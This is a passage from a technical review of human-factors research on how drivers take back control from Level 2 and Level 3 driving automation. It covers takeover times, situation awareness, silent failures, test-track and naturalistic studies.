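Each of the last three rows is based on five or fewer studies. The types of warning differ because someone looking at a phone can miss an icon on the instrument panel but will usually hear a tone or feel the seat vibrate.

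Using a handheld device delays takeover far more than a hands-free task does. The driver has to put the device down and move an arm back to the wheel, which can take longer than seeing and understanding the warning. Tasks that only involved listening or thinking had no clear effect on average takeover time.

Because several of these factors vary together, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each one separately. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider. When only one factor changes, the predicted time rises to 3.43 seconds if the situation is not urgent, 2.71 seconds with a handheld device, and 2.58 seconds with other traffic to consider. It falls to 1.62 seconds if the automation is Level 2 instead of Level 3.

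Urgency matters in interpreting all the other figures, because drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they act. Takeover time therefore reflects how much of a hurry drivers are in as well as how fast they can move. A short time may mean only that the situation was dangerous, so Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average as a design target.

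The effect of repetition suggests that many published times are shorter than drivers would take in a real first encounter. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. The practice continues in newer work. In *Data underlying the research on driver takeover responses in conditionally automated driving* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), each of 57 drivers completed nine takeovers.

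### Why the slowest drivers matter

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the average driver in the meta-analysis acts after the car has travelled about 82 metres. Allowing 90 metres, or 3 seconds, would be enough for that driver but too little for many others, because takeover times are skewed. Nobody can respond in much less than a second, but a few people take very long, and they are the most likely to crash.

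Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, with a mean of 2.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds:

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Slower than 95% of drivers | 5.7 s | 171 m |
| Slower than 99% of drivers | 8.0 s | 240 m |

About 2% of these drivers would still not have acted after 7 seconds, two and a half times the mean. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the figure at only 0.3%, so a designer who assumed that shape would underestimate the number of late drivers about sevenfold.

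Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that a participant who never reacts has no takeover time, so is left out of the mean. In a collision scenario, no recorded takeover time can exceed the time budget. Averages and spreads tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.82 across the studies), so a condition with a high mean probably also has more very slow responses. But experiments with a few dozen alert volunteers provide almost no information about drivers who have fallen asleep.

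### Evidence-accumulation models

A list of factors cannot predict how a driver will respond to a failure that nobody has tested. For this, researchers use models of how people decide to act. In an evidence-accumulation model, signs of a threat add up in the driver's mind until they reach a threshold, at which point the driver brakes or steers. The basic equation is:

dA/dt = k × E(t) + noise

A is the evidence collected so far, E(t) is the strength of the evidence at time t, and k is the weight the driver gives it. The driver starts to respond when A reaches the threshold, θ. With constant evidence and no noise, this takes θ ÷ (k × E) seconds, and moving a hand or foot takes additional time. Evidence half as strong takes twice as long to reach the threshold.

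The noise accounts for variation in takeover times from one occasion to the next, and the model also explains why this variation is larger for mild threats. If the threshold is 1 and evidence builds up at 0.5 per second, the decision takes 2 seconds. Random variation in that rate between 0.4 and 0.6 gives decision times from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. With a milder threat, evidence might build up at 0.25 per second, so the decision takes 4 seconds, and the same variation of 0.1 either way gives times from 2.9 to 6.7 seconds. This range is wider and stretches further on the slow side, as the range of measured takeover times does.

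When a car closes on a vehicle ahead, the driver's main evidence is looming, the growth of that vehicle's image in the driver's view. The image's growth rate relative to its size is 1 ÷ time to collision (TTC), so looming is weaker when the driver has more time to respond. For a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry, the image grows by about 14% per second at 210 metres (a TTC of 7 seconds) and by 50% per second at 60 metres (a TTC of 2 seconds).

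A takeover request gives the driver a burst of strong evidence, but in a silent failure the driver can rely only on the road and the car's behaviour. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Piccinini and colleagues applied such models to silent failures of adaptive cruise control (ACC). Drivers braked later than they did when driving manually, and later still when the failure was less critical. The model could reproduce this if drivers either collected evidence more slowly under automation or counted only the looming beyond what the car would be expected to deal with.

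The version with expectations describes a problem specific to supervising automation. A manual driver who sees brake lights knows her car won't brake unless she does. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) on, she expects the car to slow down and has to wait to see whether it does. If she expects it to brake late, a failure looks normal for longer. This is one reason to show drivers what the car is about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) explores this approach with displays designed to help people catch silent failures.

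### Silent failures

Mole and colleagues, most of them at the University of Leeds, ran a simulator experiment on silent steering failures. The car steered itself round a constant bend until a steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road. The researchers varied the error from negligible to severe. Participants had to keep the car on the road and took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In some trials they also counted particular letters in a spoken stream.

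Because the danger depended on how fast the car was drifting, the team measured the time left before the car would leave the road. On average, without the listening task:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available when the failure began

With 3 seconds available, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds, leaving 1.4. With 6 seconds, they took over after about 3.5, leaving 2.5. For each extra second available, they used 0.64 seconds before responding and kept 0.36 as a safety margin. Responses to the milder failures also varied more. About 61% of the variation was between responses by the same person, compared with 35% between people, so a driver who reacts quickly on one occasion may be slow on another.

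An accumulation model predicts slower responses to milder failures, but such responses do not prove the model correct. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler possibility, in which drivers act as soon as the error they see exceeds a fixed size. A driver who waited until the car was a set distance off course would also respond later to a gentle drift, and with more time left.

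The listening task reduced the remaining time by about 0.1 seconds and made responses roughly 10% more variable. The effect was small, but the meta-analysis had found no clear effect of such tasks. Drivers who are thinking about something else may notice an alarm more easily than a slow drift.

The Leeds participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, concludes that only a small proportion of drivers avoid trouble after a silent failure. It cites an experiment in which even people who were watching the road strayed out of their lane. The Leeds result probably overstates how well drivers respond. Participants had nothing else to look at, and they were waiting for a steering error because every 15-second trial contained one, however slight. When Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate other plausible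 failures, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

### Applying the results to Level 2

The meta-analysis seems to show that Level 2 drivers take over faster, but only 62 of its 520 average takeover times come from Level 2 experiments. In those experiments, participants were usually watching the road because the experimenter had asked them to, and the hazards tended to be more urgent. The team also left out studies in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars require. Drivers who already have a hand on the wheel might take over even faster.

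When the same experiment tested takeovers with and without a request, drivers were 0.58 seconds slower without one. Across all the studies, however, the 34 averages without a request have a mean of 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds for those with one. The experiments without requests were mostly at Level 2, with shorter time budgets and fewer secondary tasks, and these differences hide the benefit of the request in the overall means.

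Level 2 takeovers on real roads often happen without a takeover request, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) times the driver's actions from the moment the system disengages. Simulators are useful for timing takeovers without a request, despite their artificial traffic, because an experimenter who causes a silent failure knows when it began.

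Even when a car issues a warning, the warning may come too late to help. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that takeover requests came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Both are shorter than the quickest of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis. The driver would then have to notice the problem unaided, as in a silent failure.

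TD2D, a public simulator dataset from 2025 on distracted Level 2 driving, contains 500 takeovers by 50 drivers under ten task conditions, with recordings of heart activity, skin conductance and eye movements. Researchers can use it to test whether these signals can predict a slow takeover. Drivers averaged ten takeovers each, so they knew what to expect after the first one or two, a weakness TD2D shares with most earlier experiments. Hwang, Choi and Kim, in *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, study Level 2 drivers doing listening tasks, which leave the eyes and hands free but may still occupy the mind.

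## Simulator experiments on regaining awareness and control

A driver can brake within two seconds of an alarm without knowing whether a car is in the next lane. Researchers therefore measure, besides takeover time, how long drivers take to understand what is happening around them and to steer and brake steadily.

The physical return to driving is the quickest part of taking back control. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) note in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* that drivers in Gold and colleagues' BMW simulator looked up from their task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) describe in *Take over!* an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues (2016) in which drivers got their eyes and hands back into position quickly, but those who had been doing a secondary task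 processed the situation less well and strayed further from the lane centre. In a Level 2 car that requires hands on the wheel, the driver can skip most of the physical return but may still have to work out what the traffic is doing.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The usual description of situation awareness comes from a 1995 model by the engineer Mica Endsley. Its levels are perception, comprehension and projection, and each builds on the one before.

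Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway when her car issues a takeover request. A lorry has stopped 210 metres ahead, which gives her a time budget of 7 seconds. The obvious way to avoid it is to move into the lane to her left.

She checks her mirror and sees a car in that lane, 30 metres behind (perception). She can't judge its speed from one glance, but when she looks again, its image has grown, and she realises that it is gaining on her (comprehension). The car is doing 36 m/s and closing the gap by 6 metres every second, so it will draw level in 5 seconds and block the lane when she needs it to escape (projection).

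If she works this out within 3 seconds, she still has 120 metres and can stop by braking firmly, at 3.75 m/s². If she notices the danger only when the car is beside her, after 5 seconds, she has 60 metres left and needs an emergency stop at 7.5 m/s². In both cases, her hands could have been on the wheel for most of that time.

### How long drivers need to take in the traffic

To time this process, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

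Participants knew which lane each car was in after about 3 seconds. Their count of the cars did not reliably improve after about 7 seconds, nor did their estimates of position after about 12, but their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Eye tracking showed that people divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors in the first few seconds, and later switched between them less often. This suggests that speed came last because they located the cars first and only then followed them for long enough to see how they were moving.

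The 20-second figure partly reflects how similar the speeds were. No car's speed differed from the participant's by more than 2.5 m/s, and drivers should be able to judge a car closing at 6 m/s sooner. But the clips were easier than a real takeover because participants were alert, had no secondary task and knew they would have to reproduce the scene. Lu and colleagues therefore warn that drivers may need longer.

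All participants began each clip knowing nothing about the traffic. A Level 2 driver who has glanced at a phone for two seconds still remembers most of what was there before, so these times apply best to drivers who have not been watching for a while. Such drivers may not realise how much they have missed. Participants who felt short of time did not reliably do worse than the others, which suggests that drivers are poor judges of their own readiness.

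The 2020 experiment added hazard clips, in which the car ahead braked to a standstill and other cars could block the left lane, the right lane or both. The 32 student participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. When they watched for 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly in about 75 to 80% of the hazard clips.

The hazard made little difference to how well participants reconstructed the scene, except in the one-second clips. At the end of those clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there was none. The hazard, a stopped car, held their gaze when they needed to find out what was around them.

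Endsley treated situation awareness as a precondition for good decisions, and these results only partly support that. Participants who made larger errors about speed tended to make worse decisions (a correlation of −0.43), but errors in the number and position of cars were not correlated with decision quality. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly steered right, they left that car out of the rebuilt scene 31% of the time. Some may have guessed, and others may have forgotten the car because they rated the danger before rebuilding the scene. Critics argue that methods that stop the action to ask questions test memory as much as awareness.

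### Hazards that drivers miss after taking over

A latent hazard is a place where a danger could appear, such as a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. Drivers have to predict the danger to know where to look, so looking at the right spot is evidence of projection.

In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) had simulator drivers resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared, while another group drove manually throughout. Lu and colleagues report that drivers returning from automation needed at least 8 seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as the manual group. They also cite Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), who found that drivers detected more hazards with 6 seconds than with 4.

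This kind of lapse usually causes no harm, because most of the time no pedestrian steps out. Neither takeover time nor collision counts would reveal it.

### Steadying the steering

Drivers who understand the situation may still not steer well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) used data from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway in the Leeds simulator to study the first minute of manual driving after automation switched off. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road centre for 10 seconds or more.

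Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after either kind of switch-off, then a great many for the next 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Their gaze also wandered for up to 40 seconds if the automation had switched off because they were looking away, but it was steadier after a scheduled switch-off.

The 40-second figure is uncertain because some of the variation may have been ordinary steering, and Merat and colleagues did not report a fully manual drive for comparison. They also could not separate the effects of inattention from those of surprise, since drivers could predict the scheduled switch-offs but not the others.

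Part of the difficulty may be physical. A small turn of the wheel moves the car sideways more quickly at higher speed, so a driver who switches the automation on in slow traffic and takes over at motorway speed has to adjust their steering. Russell, Harbott and colleagues at Stanford University studied this adjustment using a real car on a track, in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016).

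In the experiment Kubota (2016) describes for Stanford News, 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course with a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering for the next ten. In one version they reduced the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so the same hand movement turned the front wheels seven and a half times as far. Drivers knew about the change and could try it on the straight, but still wobbled through the lane change. When the researchers restored the normal ratio, drivers turned the wheel too little. They did not need to readapt after a change in how heavy the steering felt.

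None of the drivers missed the turns, and a real change of speed would probably alter the steering much less than the experiment did. Warnings still have limits, because the drivers needed practice even though they had been told what would happen.

### Why a faster response can be worse

Besides the lowest TTC and the hardest braking, researchers judge the quality of a takeover by the largest steering angle and the variation in lane position. The last is a standard deviation:

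lane deviation = √(average of (position − average position)²)

If a car spends half its time 0.2 metres left of its average position and half 0.2 metres right of it, its lane deviation is 0.2 metres.

These measures can disagree. Take the stopped lorry 210 metres ahead again, and two drivers at 30 m/s who brake steadily without changing lane:

| | Quick driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| Starts braking after | 1 s | 2.5 s |
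| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Lowest TTC | 6.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Stops short of the lorry by | 124 m | 23 m |

The quicker driver does better on takeover time and minimum time to collision (TTC), but makes an emergency stop with more than 100 metres to spare. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that abrupt braking is uncomfortable and puts pressure on following vehicles, which raises the risk of a crash. The slower driver may have used the extra 1.5 seconds to check the mirrors.

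Lane deviation can mislead in a different way. In the Leeds experiment it was lowest in the first 10 seconds, when drivers were hardly correcting their steering. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane, and it stayed there for a while with little steering. Measuring only those 10 seconds would have made the drivers appear to be in good control.

### Awareness and spare mental capacity

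Liang, Kästle and colleagues examined whether awareness improves every part of a takeover or only some. Drivers took over on a simulated two-lane motorway with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover, they watched a blue box move around a display and pressed a button when its position matched a target or its own position one or two steps earlier. They then had 7 seconds to avoid a collision by changing lanes.

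The researchers compared situation awareness with spare capacity, which is how capable drivers feel of handling the takeover minus how demanding they find it. They assessed both with questionnaires and eye tracking. Using data from 466 takeovers, they built a statistical model to predict each part of the takeover from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and checked how much the model's error fell when they added awareness or spare capacity.

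| What the model predicted | Fall in error with awareness added | Fall in error with spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | Not reliable |
| Time to look back at the road | 10% | Not reliable |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | Not reliable | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | Not reliable | 14% |
| Hardest braking | Not reliable | 13% |
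| Lowest TTC | Not reliable | Not reliable |

Drivers with better awareness looked up and pressed the button sooner, while those with more spare capacity made their first deliberate response sooner and drove more smoothly afterwards. This fits the idea that looking up is close to a reflex, whereas choosing and carrying out a manoeuvre takes mental effort.

The evidence on spare capacity is weaker than it appears in the table, because drivers rated it after each takeover. A driver who has just braked hard may decide the task was difficult, so a poor takeover could cause the low rating. Some of the eye measures have the same problem because they included how long the driver looked at the mirrors during the takeover.

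Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, varied mental load directly and found much less effect on how people drove. Before taking over, their 38 simulator drivers had no secondary task, held a conversation, or did a spoken memory task. They took over because a pedestrian had walked into the road or a stationary vehicle was blocking the left lane.

The type of hazard had the largest effect on the manoeuvre. Drivers took about 15 seconds to complete it with the pedestrian and 9 with the stationary vehicle, and their average braking was 3.3 and 2.1 m/s² respectively. Neither secondary task reliably changed these figures, although some differences between the hazards were larger after a task. For example, the difference in how much drivers varied their speed was larger with conversation.

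This does not show that mental load is harmless. Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first action, which leaves out any delay before it. They also recorded the car's movements only once a second, so they could have missed a brief peak in braking. A moving pedestrian may take longer to deal with than a stationary vehicle, whatever the driver's state. The workload ratings are harder to reconcile with the spare-capacity explanation, because drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than those after no task.

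### What helps drivers recover

Earlier warnings have the most evidence behind them. Besides the work on latent hazards, Lu and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Mok and colleagues (2015) in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. Van den Beukel and van der Voort (2013) found fewer accidents and higher self-rated awareness when drivers had more time.

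The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as warnings come earlier but worsen again when they come much too early. Early warnings also suit only events that the car can foresee, such as the motorway exits that Tan and Zhang (2022) used in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*.

Displays can help before anything goes wrong. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yang and colleagues (2018) used a strip of lights to show drivers what the automation was doing and where there might be a hazard. With the lights, drivers were more likely to look at the road while the automation was on. When they took over, they were more likely to steer and less likely to brake hard as their first response. Steering is an improvement only if the next lane is clear, so the increased attention to the road is the more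 useful result for Level 2.

Another approach is to interrupt the secondary task periodically. Köhn and colleagues (2019) found that this led to faster takeovers and higher self-rated awareness. Merat and colleagues' system was harsher because it switched off when drivers looked away. By the third time, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. Until they learned, they had to take control when they were least prepared for it.

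In a staged handover, the car returns control gradually, for example by continuing to help with the steering for a few seconds. Simulator results suggest that this works better when the automation starts the transition. When drivers choose to take over, limiting their control worsens performance and comfort, perhaps because they already know what they want to do. Level 2 drivers often take over by choice, so a staged system would have to detect a deliberate turn of the wheel and hand over full control at once.

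## Test-track experiments with unexpected hazards

Drivers in a simulator know that a crash cannot hurt them, and they feel little or no force when they swerve. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) warns that both may change how people respond. On a test track, the car and its motion are real, and researchers can still stage the same hazard for everyone. But the road is empty, and an experimenter usually sits in the car. Wang and Zhou add that test-track studies are small and scripted.

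Pipkorn and her colleagues in Gothenburg used Wizard-of-Oz cars, which were controlled by a hidden driver in the middle of the back seat. This allowed participants to experience almost faultless automation before it failed to respond to a hazard.

### A reliable car that ignored an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how people respond when a car that has driven well for half an hour fails to avoid something in its path. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the recordings of 76 of the drivers in more detail.

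Before the drive, the researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They gave examples of things the car would not handle, including potholes and objects in the lane. Sixteen people read these instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training.

The car, a 2016 Volvo XC90, then followed another vehicle around a rural-road track at up to 70 km/h. A test leader in the back watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered an attention reminder after long or repeated glances away. The first reminder was a message on the instrument panel. If the driver ignored it, stronger reminders followed, adding cues such as a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They saw a message if they let go for more than 5 seconds and heard a sound after 10.

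After 30 minutes, the car came over a crest and the driver could see an object in the lane, 206 metres or about 11 seconds ahead. The object was a garbage bag for 46 drivers and an inflatable car for 30. The vehicle in front soon blocked the view, then swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres away, leaving the driver 3 seconds to avoid it. The participant's car did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

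A driver who took one second to respond at 70 km/h would have had about 40 metres left, enough to stop by braking firmly at 4.7 m/s². Most drivers steered round the object, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit it. The table shows how the crashes were distributed. The trust groups are based on how much drivers said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
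|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands off wheel allowed | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the drivers who crashed braked. About half started to steer, but too late, and a third never touched the wheel.

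Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier. They started steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for a matching group without the requirement, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Did drivers expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to an "automation expectation mismatch", meaning that the drivers expected the car to avoid the object. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it would not. Most of those who avoided the object had either not expected the car to act or been unsure. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have influenced the drivers who crashed more than the instructions did. Such an expectation can delay the response of even a driver who is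 watching closely, as in the silent ACC failures described earlier.

Another possibility is that the drivers noticed the object too late. To test this, Pipkorn and colleagues looked in the video for the first sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a body movement. Drivers who crashed generally showed surprise later than those who did not, so late recognition probably played a part.

When drivers noticed the object does not fully explain how late they steered. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the high-trust drivers started steering only 1.10 seconds before reaching it and the low-trust drivers 1.91 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Similarly, drivers who encountered the inflatable car showed surprise two seconds earlier than those who encountered the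 bag, but did not steer reliably earlier.

Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who escaped, although the difference was not significant at the study's strict 0.01 threshold (p = 0.028). Trust may have delayed the response in both groups, and some drivers may have recognized the problem too late to recover.

Most of the drivers who crashed were mistakenly confident that the car would respond, so hesitation over who should act probably does not explain most of the crashes. Uncertainty was common among the drivers who avoided the object, perhaps because a driver who doubts the car gets ready to act.

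The researchers asked about trust and expectations only after the event, which weakens this account. Someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say that the car should have avoided it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They also cite Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who manipulated trust in an experiment and found more collisions when trust was high, which makes a causal link more plausible.

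The participants were also Volvo employees riding with a test leader, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. But the participants in the next experiment had the same reasons to assume this, and none of them crashed.

### The same obstacle when drivers knew their role

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the event with the inflatable car and 48 other drivers. Fifteen drove with ACC and steered for themselves. The other 33 were in a car that appeared to drive itself without supervision. They could read or use a phone until the car issued a takeover request, 9 or 18 seconds before the object. They then had to switch off the automation and drive manually.

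| | ACC | Request 9 s before | Request 18 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Saw the object before the lead vehicle swerved | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Understood that they had to act | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Average start of steering, before reaching the object | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ACC group is the closest comparison with Level 2 because those drivers also received no warning. None of the 15 ACC drivers crashed, compared with 8 of the 30 Level 2 drivers. If automating the steering made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who are already steering have no reason to expect the car to steer round an obstacle. But all the ACC drivers had seen the object from the crest, so closer attention to the road may also have helped them.

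In the group with the 9-second request, 11 of the 17 drivers had not seen the object before the vehicle in front swerved, yet all of them avoided it, so three seconds was enough for people who knew they were driving. This is strong evidence that late recognition alone did not cause the crashes in the first experiment, although drivers who had just taken over may also have been more alert.

### Driving after automation

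The drivers who received a request also steered and braked less harshly than simulator results had suggested. Their peak lateral and longitudinal accelerations were at most about 1.2 times those of the ACC group, whereas Gold and colleagues had found two- to threefold increases over manual driving in the BMW simulator.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for lasting effects of automation in 17 drivers, using a road-work zone marked out with cones. Participants encountered the zone during manual driving, after about 4.5 minutes of automation, and after 14 minutes of automation. They played a game while the car drove itself. The takeover request came 5 to 6 seconds before the vehicle in front moved aside and revealed the cones.

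No driver hit a cone, and participants drove almost as well after automation as they did manually. After the longer period of automation, four drivers needed a second attempt to switch the system off, perhaps because they had forgotten how. The test was fairly easy, since participants had already driven through the zone manually.

Pipkorn attributes part of the difference from simulator results to timing. In many simulator experiments, the takeover request comes just as the hazard appears, whereas in the track experiments drivers could put down a phone and reach for the wheel before they had to deal with the hazard. With the inflatable car, participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel and 4.4 to 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, which required holding down two buttons.

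Three drivers in the 18-second group were much slower, taking at least 10 seconds to switch off the automation, and would probably have responded too late or crashed with the 9-second request. The track experiments had both earlier requests and more realistic driving, so they cannot show which of the two reduced the aftereffects. They also provide little evidence about silent failures in Level 2 cars.

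### Bringing the driver's eyes back

Victor and colleagues found that, without attention reminders, drivers sometimes looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time. At 70 km/h, a car travels nearly 800 metres in that time.

Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested whether reminders work better when ignoring them has consequences. On a closed track, drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to take hold of the wheel or switch the system back on. Pipkorn reports that drivers were then better at handling a silent failure in which the car drifted out of its lane. Mueller and colleagues note, however, that some drivers on test tracks stop paying attention long enough to trigger last-resort measures such as a lockout.

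This is consistent with the Volvo result on hands. In the Llaneras experiment, drivers had to take the wheel because they had not been looking, so the requirement also enforced visual attention. A driver holding the wheel may also feel a steering error and correct it by reflex, but cannot feel that the car has failed to detect an obstacle. Pipkorn suggests that occasionally having to apply force to the wheel might keep drivers more involved than resting their hands on it.

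Blanco and colleagues (2015) at Virginia Tech ran a test-track study for the US road safety regulator, comparing takeover alerts of different urgency. One alert was urgent from the start. Another built up in four stages, from a tone and an informational message to a repeated urgent tone with a red display. The team gave the urgent alert both with and without a hazard outside the car, which helps separate responses to the alert from responses to the danger.

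Mueller and colleagues cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), who found that even after fairly brief use, drivers develop a sense of how long they have before a reminder starts. They can then look up just before one starts, so fewer alerts do not necessarily mean that drivers are paying more attention.

An alert can also direct drivers' attention to the instrument panel instead of the road. In *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each received four take-over requests in a Wizard-of-Oz car on Swedish public roads. They always switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but after 72% of the requests they looked first at the instrument panel, where the message appeared. A few switched the automation off without looking at the road. In a companion study, drivers took about 15 seconds to get back to watching the road as much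 as they did in manual driving. Text reminders in Level 2 cars could have a similar effect, since reading one also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

### What gaze measurements miss

Drivers' long-term gaze helped to predict the Volvo crashes. Tivesten and colleagues (2019) analysed where drivers looked during the half hour beforehand and found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to attention reminders were another warning sign.

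Unusually concentrated gaze on the centre of the road also predicted crashing, although a score based on the share of time spent looking ahead would rank these drivers among the most attentive. In the final seconds, such a score would not have distinguished drivers who crashed from those who avoided the object, because both groups looked ahead more than 90% of the time for most of the approach once the object had come into view.

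Researchers can therefore use gaze to identify drivers who are poorly placed to see a hazard, but not those who see it and wait for the car to act. Drivers who look at the road equally often with automation on and off may still be less ready to intervene with it on. A simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found no consistent difference in how soon drivers looked at a hazard, but those using hands-off automation started to brake or steer later and let the time to collision fall further.

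A car that monitored only where the driver was looking would not have alerted most of the 21 drivers in the last two seconds before they hit the object. Researchers can gauge readiness better by also recording when drivers move their hands or feet towards the controls, or by asking them during the drive what they expect the car to do next.

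## Naturalistic comparisons of driving with the system on and off

Unlike most of the track experiments, naturalistic studies show what drivers do with no researcher in the car. Researchers usually compare the same drivers with Level 2 on and off. If drivers use their phones more often with the system on, the system may be the cause. But drivers choose when to switch it on, so differences in the road, the traffic, their plans or their mood could also explain the increase.

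### How drivers' choices affect the comparison

Drivers tend to use Level 2 systems when driving is easy. In the Virginia Tech loan study, Russell and colleagues found that people were less likely to switch the system on in heavy traffic, in rain or away from interstate highways. Easy conditions may also tempt drivers to pick up a phone, whether or not the system is on.

Suppose a driver's phone use depends only on the road:

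| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her driving on quiet motorways | 90% | 40% |
| Time on the phone, quiet motorways | 30% | 30% |
| Time on the phone, other roads | 10% | 10% |
| Time on the phone, all roads | 28% | 18% |

She appears to use her phone far more with the system on, although it has no effect on her at all.

The same problem arises with fatigue. Cooper and colleagues found that automation did not by itself make drivers more tired or fidgety. They chose to use it when there was little to do and they were at risk of fatigue anyway.

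To make the comparison fairer, researchers take their system-off recordings from times when Level 2 was available, because the car was going fast enough and the lane markings were visible, but the driver had not switched it on. Klauer, Han and colleagues explain in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)* that otherwise any difference could be due to the kinds of road where people can use Level 2. In the example above, this rule would exclude most of the driving in town.

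Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, matched individual clips, pairing each clip of a car owner using Level 2 with one of the same owner driving without it. Both clips came from the same part of the day and the same part of the week (weekday or weekend), with speeds within 5 mph of each other. They used only one clip per trip so that a single sleepy or busy journey could not count several times.

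Matching controls only for conditions that researchers have recorded and chosen to match. In *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues compared drivers in their seventies with younger drivers and found that both groups drove faster with Level 2 on. They point out that a free-flowing motorway suits both Level 2 and high speeds, so driving conditions may explain the result even though the system was available in every clip.

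Cameras also cannot record why a driver switched the system on or left it off. A driver who wants to answer a message may turn on Level 2 first, in which case the message led to the use of automation rather than the reverse. Another driver may leave it off because she enjoys driving. Dunn and colleagues mention both possibilities but had no information about drivers' reasons.

### Drivers new to the technology

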